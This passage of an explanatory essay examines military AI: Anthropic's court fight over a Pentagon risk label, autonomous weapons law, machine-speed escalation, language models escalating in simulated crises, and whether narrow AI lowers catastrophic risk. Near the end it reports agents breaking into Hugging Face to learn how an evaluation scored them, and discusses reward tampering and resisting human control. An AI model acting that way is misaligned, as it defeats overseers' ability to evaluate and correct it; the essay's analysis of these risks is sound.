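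The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed a parallel designation under a different law and ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a national-security risk covered by that law. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges worried at the hearing in May that such a model is unpredictable whatever its maker intends. The third, Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach".

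The majority's worry about unreliability is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier of large language models, including those that replaced Anthropic. It is also an odd reason to reject Anthropic's terms, since the company had cited the same unreliability for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

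Neither court had to decide how much human control a weapon needs. Even Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many others had never raised the same concerns. A company's terms are therefore a weak safeguard, and Anthropic could not even have detected a breach. The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments should make such rules, but that is a reason for Congress to write them into law, where a defence secretary could not change them by memorandum.

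### A ban, limits or existing law

The best argument for a ban is that when software selects a person to kill, nobody has judged whether that person may be attacked. A ban would also be clearer than a phrase like "appropriate levels", and it would be easier to agree on before armies depend on the weapons. In 1995 the CCW's members banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. Autonomous drones are harder to ban because they are more useful, and because a software update that an inspector could not detect from outside could turn a drone that follows a truck its operator chose into one that searches for trucks itself.

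A ban might also leave out the countries that matter most. After the CCW failed to prohibit anti-personnel mines, a group of states agreed a separate ban in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty still greatly reduced the use and trade of mines. However, five European countries that border Russia have recently left it, which suggests that states are less likely to keep such commitments when they fear invasion.

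Supporters of limits point out that the same autonomy can be fairly safe in one place and reckless in another. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and human supervision. A drone that attacks whatever its detector flags will meet fewer false positives in a smaller area, and a commander can examine a small area before launch. Such limits would let a ship defend itself against missiles, although civilians may be present at sea too, as the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 showed. But states would have to agree on numerical limits, and an enemy could rarely check whether a drone had obeyed them.

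Opponents of new rules argue that the law already forbids the worst outcomes, such as attacks on civilians, whatever the technology, and that a state that ignores existing law would probably ignore a new treaty too. The United States has also argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise, so a broad ban might lead to more civilian deaths. The strongest evidence for the case against new rules comes from Gaza and Minab, where people approved the attacks. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore have changed little, while better compliance with the existing duty to verify targets could have saved many lives.

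However, that duty depends on what is "feasible", and faster targeting makes the meaning of that word less clear. A reviewer with 72 seconds per target may do everything feasible in that time. Whether the army should have allowed more time is a separate question, and for a fixed site it usually could have. Governments could address this in their own rules by requiring evidence independent of the software before an attack on a fixed site, and a record of which system proposed the target. They could do this without Russia's consent in Geneva.

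## Machine-speed escalation, from 1983 to 2026

The laws of war apply to each attack separately, but a war can escalate as two armed forces react to each other. Automation can speed up these reactions until nobody has time to stop the escalation, even if every system works as designed. In the best-known false alarm of the Cold War, one officer had a few minutes to decide whether his computer's warning was real.

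### Stanislav Petrov's five minutes

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in a bunker near Moscow, in charge of checking warnings from the Soviet Union's new satellites. The satellites were designed to detect the hot exhaust of missiles rising from American bases. Ground radars gave Soviet leaders about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites were supposed to extend that to about 30. A siren sounded, and the computer reported one launch, then four more. It rated the reliability of the alert as "highest".

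Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the computer mistook sunlight for missile exhaust. The satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun were in line that night, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite. The satellite's designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out stray sunlight, but in this rare alignment the angle let in much more.

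Petrov had other evidence. In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls that a separate group of operators had seen no missiles, although his instructions were to rely on the computer. The alert had also passed 28 or 29 checks, which seemed to him too good to be true. According to Forden and colleagues, he also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He decided in under five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), and reported a malfunction. He put his odds of being right at 50–50 and learned 23 minutes later that he was.

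The BBC article says Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if Petrov had confirmed the attack. That is probably an exaggeration. At least three levels of command stood between his bunker and any decision, and Soviet plans at the time called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but others would have had time to correct a mistake.

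During an American false alarm three years earlier, people with better information responded worse. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig reconstructs the incident, which began when a faulty 47-cent chip inserted the digit 2 into messages about the number of incoming missiles. On 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. Officers there could also see satellite and radar data, which showed no attack, but about two minutes after the first warning they ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

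The main warning centre gave the all-clear after three minutes, but the alert took 33 minutes to end, and by then an airborne command post had taken off in the Pacific. The fault returned three days later, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers were following checklists written for a surprise attack, which had no option for when they stopped believing the machine.

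### From flash crash to "flash war"

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts at 2:32 p.m. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion and tied to an index of large American companies. The company's program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume rose as prices fell, so the program's rule called for faster selling just as buyers were disappearing.

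By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they had nearly recovered.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest trading programs behaved during the crash as they normally did, buying and selling quickly without holding much. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale, so the market could fail without any program malfunctioning.

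Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, drew the military comparison in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). In a "flash war", automated forces would respond to one another so quickly that a small incident would become a large battle before commanders understood it. For example, a patrol drone might swerve to avoid a collision, a rival's drone might classify the swerve as an attack and fire, and both fleets might then follow their rules for returning fire. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer also expect autonomous weapons to make crises less stable, and expect an arms race to spread them.

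A flash war might not need fully autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which the United States and China stumble into a limited nuclear exchange. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and their leaders authorise the nuclear strikes themselves.

The comparison with markets fails in several ways, some of which make war look more dangerous. An exchange can stop everyone's trading at once, but two hostile armies have no equivalent institution between them. After the crash, regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes military circuit breakers that would automatically restrict AI systems once fighting passed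 a set intensity. A country could install one alone, but its forces would then hold back while the enemy's kept firing, so governments would probably want some assurance that the other side had one too. Markets also tend to correct themselves because a low price attracts buyers, and an exchange can cancel a bad trade.

In other ways, military systems are less prone to rapid escalation than automated trading. A sell order costs almost nothing and arrives in a fraction of a second, while a missile is expensive, takes time to fly and empties its launcher. Armies can also choose whether to let software return fire, whereas a trading firm that refuses to automate loses business every day. No war is known to have started through machine-speed escalation.

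### How speed multiplies replies

A simple model shows why speed matters. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. One side attacks by mistake, and each side then answers with a fixed multiple, *m*, of the force it has just faced. After *n* replies,

latest attack = first attack × mⁿ

At one reply every 10 seconds, there are 30 replies in five minutes. The last reply is about 237 times the size of the first attack if *m* is 1.2 (1.2³⁰), and about 4% of its size if *m* is 0.9 (0.9³⁰).

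| Time between replies | Replies in five minutes | Final force if m = 1.2 | Final force if m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 | 1.2 times | 90% |
| 1 minute | 5 | 2.5 times | 59% |
| 10 seconds | 30 | 237 times | 4% |

The fighting grows only if the multiple is above 1. Speed determines how many replies pass before a person can step in. If someone could intervene after one minute instead of five, only six replies would have passed, and the force would have grown threefold instead of 237-fold.

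A side's multiple can exceed 1 unintentionally. If a side tries to match each attack but its sensors overestimate the force used by 20%, its multiple is 1.2. But one restrained side may be enough to prevent escalation. If one side replies with 1.5 times the force it faced and the other with 0.6 times, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.9, and the fighting dies down.

The model leaves out ammunition and distance. If the first attack was a single drone, the two sides would have launched about 1,400 drones in total after five minutes, and one side might well have run out. Few weapons can reach a target and provoke a response within 10 seconds, though an army that responds to launches need not wait for the impact. The model also doesn't fit purely defensive fire. Patriot in automatic mode reacts within seconds, but it shoots at the incoming missile rather than the country that sent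 it, so a correct interception gives the other side nothing new to respond to.

A person who can step in also has to understand what is happening. Scharre's earlier study, CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), uses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to show how long this can take. The main failures happened within 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open. Eight minutes would allow 48 replies at a rate of one every 10 seconds.

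CNAS also points out that people tend to make different mistakes, while copies of one program can all make the same mistake at once. If a hundred human pilots saw a drone swerve, some would probably hold their fire, but a hundred aircraft with the same software and data might all shoot.

### War games with autonomous forces

Nobody has observed a flash war, so researchers have tried to simulate one. RAND, an American research institute, ran a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The players directed forces in a conventional conflict involving AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give those systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

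The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. The threat is convincing because the driver can no longer swerve, but it works only if the other side notices, and a software setting may be hard to see. According to the study, machines will also probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

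One game can show how escalation might happen but not how likely it is, because the result depends on the players and on the rules its designers wrote. Most war games with autonomous forces also study something other than escalation. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game for two experiments, one with remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles and one with vehicles whose AI helped their crews understand the battlefield. They studied how the vehicles would perform in small battles, so the games provide little evidence about whether a crisis would turn into a war.

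### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes a war game played by agents built on five off-the-shelf models. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards responses people prefer. This suggests that a model's tendency to escalate depends partly on its training.

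In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Every model chose some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, so an army's choice of model would matter. A score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall cautions that results from these public models don't predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026.

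These studies test general-purpose models, so they bear only indirectly on narrow systems. An air defence computer applies fixed criteria to radar tracks rather than choosing among diplomatic and military actions, so it would contribute to escalation through a wrong classification or a hasty rule. The studies are more relevant to planning software. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that Scale AI won in 2025 with Microsoft and Anduril, uses language models to draft operational plans and test them in simulated war games, with people supervising. If such a program consistently ranked forceful options first, it could influence commanders even without launching weapons itself.

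### Early warning and hidden deterrents

Nuclear strategists call a situation stable if neither side feels pressure to strike first. Stability depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that is sure it could retaliate can wait when it receives a warning of attack. Narrow AI could affect both these warnings and countries' confidence that they could retaliate.

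*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* considers software that learns to recognise missile launches. Its developers would have to rely on simulated examples, because there are no recordings of a large nuclear attack. Enemies might also try to deceive the software, a risk that Americans for Responsible Innovation sees in military AI generally. If officers came to trust it, fewer of them might be on watch, or an officer in Petrov's position might believe a false alarm.

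Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector is hard to trust. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 first-level conferences a year about possible missile threats. If software assessed 2,000 such threats a year and mistook only one in 1,000 for an attack, it would raise two false alarms a year, or 200 in a century. If one real attack also took place in that century, about one alarm in 200 would be genuine.

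The second danger comes from software that has no connection to nuclear weapons. Countries protect their nuclear deterrents by hiding them, mainly in submarines and on lorries that carry missiles. Computer vision could search drone and satellite images for the lorries, and other programs could combine the sightings quickly enough to track them. Sensors in narrow seas, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines.

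In an invented example, a country has 20 mobile launchers. If a rival has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one, an average of ten will survive a first strike. If better tracking raises that chance to 95%, an average of one will survive, and there is a 36% chance that none will (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, assuming each launcher's fate is independent). The country's leaders might then decide to launch as soon as a warning arrived, or let local commanders launch without further orders. Either choice would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

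This can happen even if the tracking doesn't work. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a state's beliefs about what AI can do may affect stability as much as AI's actual capabilities. A government can't easily check how well a rival tracks its submarines, so it may assume the worst.

SIPRI (2025) warns that non-nuclear uses of military AI may give leaders less time to decide, and that a recommendation they can't examine may push them towards acting. A country that fears losing its leadership or its army within hours, even in a conventional war, may automate its response in advance. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for this purpose. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

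### Reasons a crisis might calm down

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also gives the opposing case, that leaders and armed forces have strong reasons not to automate a launch decision. Leaders want to keep control over nuclear escalation, and armed forces want equipment that works. According to the article, the greatest risks are likely to come from countries that doubt their second-strike capability, while those confident in it are likely to be more cautious. A separate RAND study finds that a single technology is rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, though several together can be more dangerous.

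Better sensing can prevent a false alarm from spreading. The year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both satellites at once. Software that compared such sources within seconds could give an officer more time to think and reassure a government that its rival's missiles had not moved. But an attacker could use the same information to aim, so sensors that detect launches are easier to justify as stabilising than sensors that track hidden launchers.

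Losing an uncrewed system may also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute, saying the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it harder to hold back if the aircraft had carried a crew. In the model, the loss of a machine may bring the multiple below 1.

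But uncrewed forces may also lead to more incidents, because governments will send drones where they wouldn't send pilots, and their rivals will be readier to shoot at them. RAND's players found that crewed forces might deter better, presumably because an attacker who kills soldiers expects a stronger response. Uncrewed forces could therefore make each incident less likely to escalate while making incidents more common, and the evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

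### What governments have agreed

The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined any of these commitments.

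The American wording is more demanding because "informing" a decision could cover the officers who assess a warning, while the agreement with China concerns only the decision to use the weapons. None of the commitments includes inspections, and none would stop a country from using AI to track submarines or from letting conventional forces return fire automatically. The American crews who started their engines in June 1980 were acting on human orders, and the commitments don't require that the person in the loop have time or independent evidence.

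*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests a more practical step, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Its model is the Cold War agreement under which American and Soviet officers discussed dangerous encounters between their ships. Rivals would tell each other where and how they use such systems, which might help a commander recognise a drone's swerve as a fault before anyone fired.

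## Whether keeping military AI narrow lowers catastrophic risk

Several researchers who fear an AI catastrophe recommend narrow systems because they most fear an AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Their critics accept that narrow software won't do this, but think it could still make wars more common or let a few people kill a great many. A flash war could also start between machines that have no aims of their own.

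### The case for narrow systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that people could have all the abilities of a very advanced AI without building one agent that has them all. He proposed "AI services", each of which does a bounded task. A translation service could translate better than any human and do nothing else. Developers could combine many services, including services that develop new ones.

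Drexler expects armies to give software control of fast tactical actions such as missile guidance, because an army that insisted on human decisions there might lose. He does not expect them to hand over strategy, because leaders have more time for strategic decisions, and software good enough to make those decisions could instead give leaders a list of good options. Targeting fits neither category well, because approving an attack on a moving vehicle is a quick tactical decision, while approving 1,000 attacks a day amounts to setting a policy on whom to kill.

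He concedes that AI services could help people who intend harm, and that one person's service may threaten another's military security. He also thinks linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

Aguirre considers AI most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and would let developers build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. He ranks systems by the risk that people will lose control of them, so a drone that hunts lorries by itself would rank with a program that bids at auctions, since both are autonomous but neither is general or especially intelligent. He doesn't claim that such tools are harmless, and compares a tool to a chainsaw and a general agent to a pet tiger.

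His main concession is that AI could make misuse easier. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find chemists and persuade them to do something illegal and dangerous, but a capable and obedient program would do the work without having to be persuaded. He also worries that governments could use AI to entrench their power, and he considers current AI too unreliable and insecure for weapons and command systems. For any autonomous system, he wants a guarantee that states the probability of failure, with a reason to believe it. The accuracy figures that armies have released for targeting software fall far short of that standard.

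In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the actions open to a system). They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so taking away any one of them removes most of that risk. They propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals and almost no actions open to it. Given a question, it would weigh the explanations that fit the data and return the probability of an answer. It could also estimate how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

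In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks," Yoshua Bengio and his coauthors propose restricting the intelligence and actions of narrow agents such as self-driving cars. They think this could make such agents safe enough to operate, although several such agents might collude. They concede that someone could use Scientist AI, the non-agentic system they propose, to design a biological weapon. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and having another program carry out the answers. Bengio and his coauthors would use a second Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, but they say technical measures alone won't be enough.

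Such a guard would have a harder job in war, because weapons are meant to cause harm. It would have to judge who is a civilian and whether the expected deaths are excessive. Human reviewers have struggled with these questions, often because they had poor evidence.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, says his drones, which use narrow AI, are no more likely to rebel than a "warehouse with artillery shells". He also told NPR that they are "just sort of calculators", very different from the AI that runs in data centres. Software that can only steer towards a car could not break into a computer system, as general-purpose agents have done. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how an evaluation was scoring them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning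 and collaboration* (August 2026).

### Harm without a fault

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. In an interview with Crowder (2017), he recalled a senior American defence official telling him that the department's experts saw no risk of such weapons taking over the world. Russell was instead worried that people could launch as many of them as they liked.

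*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) illustrates structural risk with the European railways of 1914. Because timetables interlocked, a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which put pressure on governments that mostly thought they were defending themselves. Historians still argue about how much this contributed to the war.

They find the same pressure in a remark by Robert Work, who approved Project Maven. He said the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". A Chinese or Russian official could make the same argument about the United States.

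Competitive pressure can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car, a narrow AI system, killed a pedestrian whom it had detected early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, fearing that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing their unit.

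Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, apply this reasoning to the decision to go to war. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons obey the law and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. Even then, they argue, an attacker that uses them loses fewer of its own people, so its leaders face less opposition at home. That makes it easier to invade a weak country, and it makes small clashes between equals more likely, any of which could escalate. Better software wouldn't solve the problem, because the effect gets stronger as the weapons improve.

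They also expect that a losing country may turn to terrorism or assassination if the invader has hardly any soldiers there to attack. With fewer soldiers present, journalists and politicians also have a harder time finding out about war crimes.

Their argument requires wars to become common enough to outweigh any fall in deaths per war. If autonomous weapons cut the deaths in an average war by 40%, total deaths would still rise once wars became more than 1.67 times as common (1 / 0.6), and twice as many wars would mean 20% more deaths. Nobody knows whether wars would become that much more common. American drone campaigns in Yemen and Somalia began well before Maven, so remote warfare had already made some attacks politically easier, and AI would extend that trend. It would also be hard to win support for the proposed remedy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want armies to keep a significant number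 of people on the battlefield, which means putting soldiers in danger partly so that their government will think harder before starting a war.

### Weapons that need few people

Russell (2016) argues in *Robots in war* that autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction, even though each one may kill only one person, because a few people can buy and program a million of them. A million Kalashnikov rifles can also kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and it takes a state to recruit, feed and supply that many soldiers.

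Ukraine shows how a shortage of pilots can limit the size of a drone attack. Its defence ministry planned to buy 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, so factories can already produce enough aircraft. But most of these drones need a pilot. At 20 missions per pilot per day, launching a million drones in one day would take 50,000 trained pilots. If the drones found their own targets, the attackers would need only enough people to prepare and release them.

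Money would be a smaller obstacle. A drone with the TFL-1 module cost about $448 in 2025, so a million would cost about $448 million. Russell told Breaking Defense that a new American M1A2 tank costs around $9 million, so a million drones would cost about as much as 50 tanks. TFL-1 is not itself such a weapon, because its pilot chooses the target.

Soldiers can also refuse an order, or warn the victims. Suppose an attack requires 10,000 people to know about it, and one person in 1,000 would give it away. If they decide independently, the chance that the secret holds is

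0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. If only ten people need to know, the chance is 99%. Refusing to fire protects victims less, since if a fifth of the soldiers refuse, the other four-fifths may go ahead. Soldiers and militias have carried out many massacres. Even so, rulers have sometimes fallen because their troops would not shoot at a crowd, and Russell notes that autonomous weapons are "immune to bribery or pleas for mercy".

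In a later account of his campaign, Russell (2022) describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that carries three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. Attackers could program a swarm to kill every male aged 12 to 60 in a city, or the members of one ethnic group. The attack would leave buildings intact and could grow gradually from ten deaths to a hundred thousand, without any single event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. If each drone worked only 80% of the time, sending three to each person would succeed 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³).

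Some of these details are optimistic for the attacker. Russell says a shipping container could hold a million such drones. A large container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves each drone a cube four centimetres wide for its motors, battery, camera and charge, even without packing material. Such small aircraft can't fly far. The 99.2% also assumes that the three drones fail for unrelated reasons, but a closed door would stop all three.

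These obstacles reduce the number of drones, but a container with 50,000 of them would still be dangerous. Poor accuracy would not reduce the danger much either. A detector that misidentifies one person in five is useless to an army that wants to obey the law, but a group planning a massacre may not care about the errors.

No such massacre is known to have happened. Russell cites a UN report that Turkish-made Kargu drones "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and treats this as an autonomous attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues are more cautious about autonomous weapons in general. They note that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used these weapons without human oversight.

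In late 2019 Russell and other experts, including opponents of a ban, discussed a compromise. States would prohibit autonomous weapons below a minimum weight and explosive charge, which would rule out swarms of tiny anti-personnel drones but allow autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell considers the compromise better than nothing, though it would accept that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons. A size limit would reduce the risk of mass killing, which a rule against general AI could not do because the software in these small drones is already very narrow.

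### Badly written rewards

A narrow program can still be misaligned if it learns from a badly written reward, a problem Lockheed Martin's dogfighting team had to correct by hand. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification and warn that a small flaw in the goal does more damage as the system gets better at pursuing it.

A more worrying case might be a hypothetical program that assigns drones to targets and earns a point whenever a damage detector reports a destroyed vehicle. If the detector can't distinguish a fresh hit from an old wreck, then even without a plan or understanding, the program will learn to attack wrecks, because they never move and always score.

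The program's abilities limit the harm it can cause. It can waste drones, but it can't break into the detector, copy itself to another computer or lie to its commander. A general agent with network access might do all three. Bengio and colleagues are especially concerned about reward tampering, in which an AI takes control of whatever scores it and then has a reason to stop people from taking that control back.

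A program limited to a few kinds of action can still do a lot of harm. A flaw in a program that commands 50 drones can cause at most 50 bad attacks before someone has to reload, but the same flaw in a program that commands 50,000 could start a war. Limiting the program's actions protects people only if the army also restricts how many weapons the program controls, and for how long.

Even a detector can have a kind of preference. Bengio and colleagues explain that a classifier trained only to estimate probabilities has no goal, but one whose training gives double weight to one class does. Developers might have a good reason for this, such as the danger of missing a rocket launcher. If the true probability that an object is a launcher is *p*, and training counts errors on real launchers double, the score that minimises the training penalty is

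score = 2p / (1 + p)

An object with an 80% chance of being a launcher would get a score of 0.89. An analyst who read that score as a probability would expect one such object in nine to be something else, when the true figure is one in five. The software would be working as its developers intended, but the analyst might not know what they intended.

### How components could become an agent

The case for narrowness also assumes that narrow systems stay narrow. The writer Gwern disputed this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a reply to the charity researcher Holden Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. In Karnofsky's account, both work out which action would best achieve some result, but a tool displays the action while an agent carries it out. If that is the whole difference, turning a tool into an agent may take very little programming. The Maven Smart System already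 ranks weapons for a target and sends the order once a person approves.

Gwern expects competition to remove that person. The reasoning rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says how much a process can gain if only part of it gets faster:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the time that stays the same)

If software takes eight minutes to prepare an attack and a person takes two to review it, making the software instant would make the process only five times as fast. After that, the army could gain speed only by shortening or abolishing the review. Gwern saw signs in the American drone programme that operators were already becoming rubber stamps, and an officer in Gaza later described 20-second reviews.

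Human review is not always the slowest step, however. A towed Ukrainian gun needs about eight minutes to hit a distant target after it is discovered, so removing a 20-second review would save only about 4% of that time. The pressure to remove human review is much greater in missile defence, where everything else happens within seconds, and for drones that have lost their radio link.

Gwern also argues that agents learn and judge better than tools. A program that can move a drone's camera to get a clearer view will identify vehicles more accurately than one limited to the video it receives. An agent can always choose to do nothing, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. This gives armies a legitimate reason to let software do more, since a second look might save a civilian. But the argument holds only with ample data and training. Current models gain much of their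 ability by learning to predict stored data, which requires no actions. An agent with more possible actions is also harder to test.

Drexler's picture of separate services is also dated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after his report, objects that the report neglected foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks instead of training a new one for each. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which restates the report's view to account for large language models, still treats general intelligence as a property of a flexible system of services. The two views are compatible, but together they describe a system in which at least one service is itself general.

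Military platforms have begun to look like that. Palantir's MetaConstellation, as Wood and colleagues describe, has a plain-language interface through which users can ask about its recommendations. Maven contained Claude during the Iran war. Neither fact makes the platform an agent, but an army could get there through a series of small changes:

- The language model answers questions about what the detectors have found.
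- It may send a drone back for a better picture.
- It keeps an objective, such as finding the launchers in one district, for a week and decides which drones and detectors to use.
- It may order an attack without asking.

Each detector would still be the same program. But by the third change, without anyone having to decide to build a general agent, the platform would have the intelligence, goal and range of actions that Bengio and colleagues consider dangerous in combination.

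Aguirre thinks composite systems can remain safe if people can follow what each part does and no single part is close to artificial general intelligence. Using a powerful general-purpose model as the coordinator puts both conditions at risk. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and that customers want agents anyway.

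Gwern accepts that laws, the fear of rare disasters and the possibility of someone hacking a whole drone fleet could slow the change. The change also requires someone to connect the language model to the drones and give it permission to use them, and a government can forbid that connection.

### Adding up the four sources

The risk of catastrophe from military AI can be written as a sum:

total risk = misalignment + misuse + accidents + structural risk

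Each term is the chance of an event that kills at least a million people within a set period, say ten years. The categories overlap, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also warns, so each possible catastrophe must be counted only once, under its main cause. Adding the terms slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, because two could happen in the same decade, but the error is small when the chances are low.

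The percentages in this table are invented.

| | General agents | Narrow AI, same amount of use | Narrow AI, much wider use | Narrow AI, strict limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Misuse | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Accidents | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Structural risk | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.0 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 2.8 |

If armies use narrow systems exactly as they would have used general agents, the risk falls by 1.9 percentage points. The other three terms add up to 4.0 points, so an increase of just under half in their total would cancel that reduction. In the third column they rise by 2.5 points, which makes the total risk higher than it would have been with general agents.

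The result depends heavily on the misalignment risk assumed for general agents. If that risk were 10%, their total risk would be 14%, and narrow systems would be safer even if all the other risks tripled, because their total would be 12.1%. If the misalignment risk were only 0.2%, an increase of slightly more than 0.1 percentage points in the other risks would cancel the benefit of narrow systems.

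The third column also needs a reason why narrowness would lead to wider use. One possibility is that officials who hear that a system can't rebel stop worrying about it and buy more, as the official who reassured Russell might have done. Narrow software also needs little enough computing power to run on a small drone. But if armies would have bought those drones anyway, alongside general agents, the same growth belongs in the first column and narrowness did not cause it. General agents could increase the other risks too, for example by helping a terrorist group plan an attack as well as carry it out.

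The answer is different for an army that uses no AI at all. It has no risk of AI misalignment, so adopting narrow systems can't reduce that risk. The effect on its overall risk depends on whether the new software increases or reduces misuse, accidents and structural risk.

### Precision and defence

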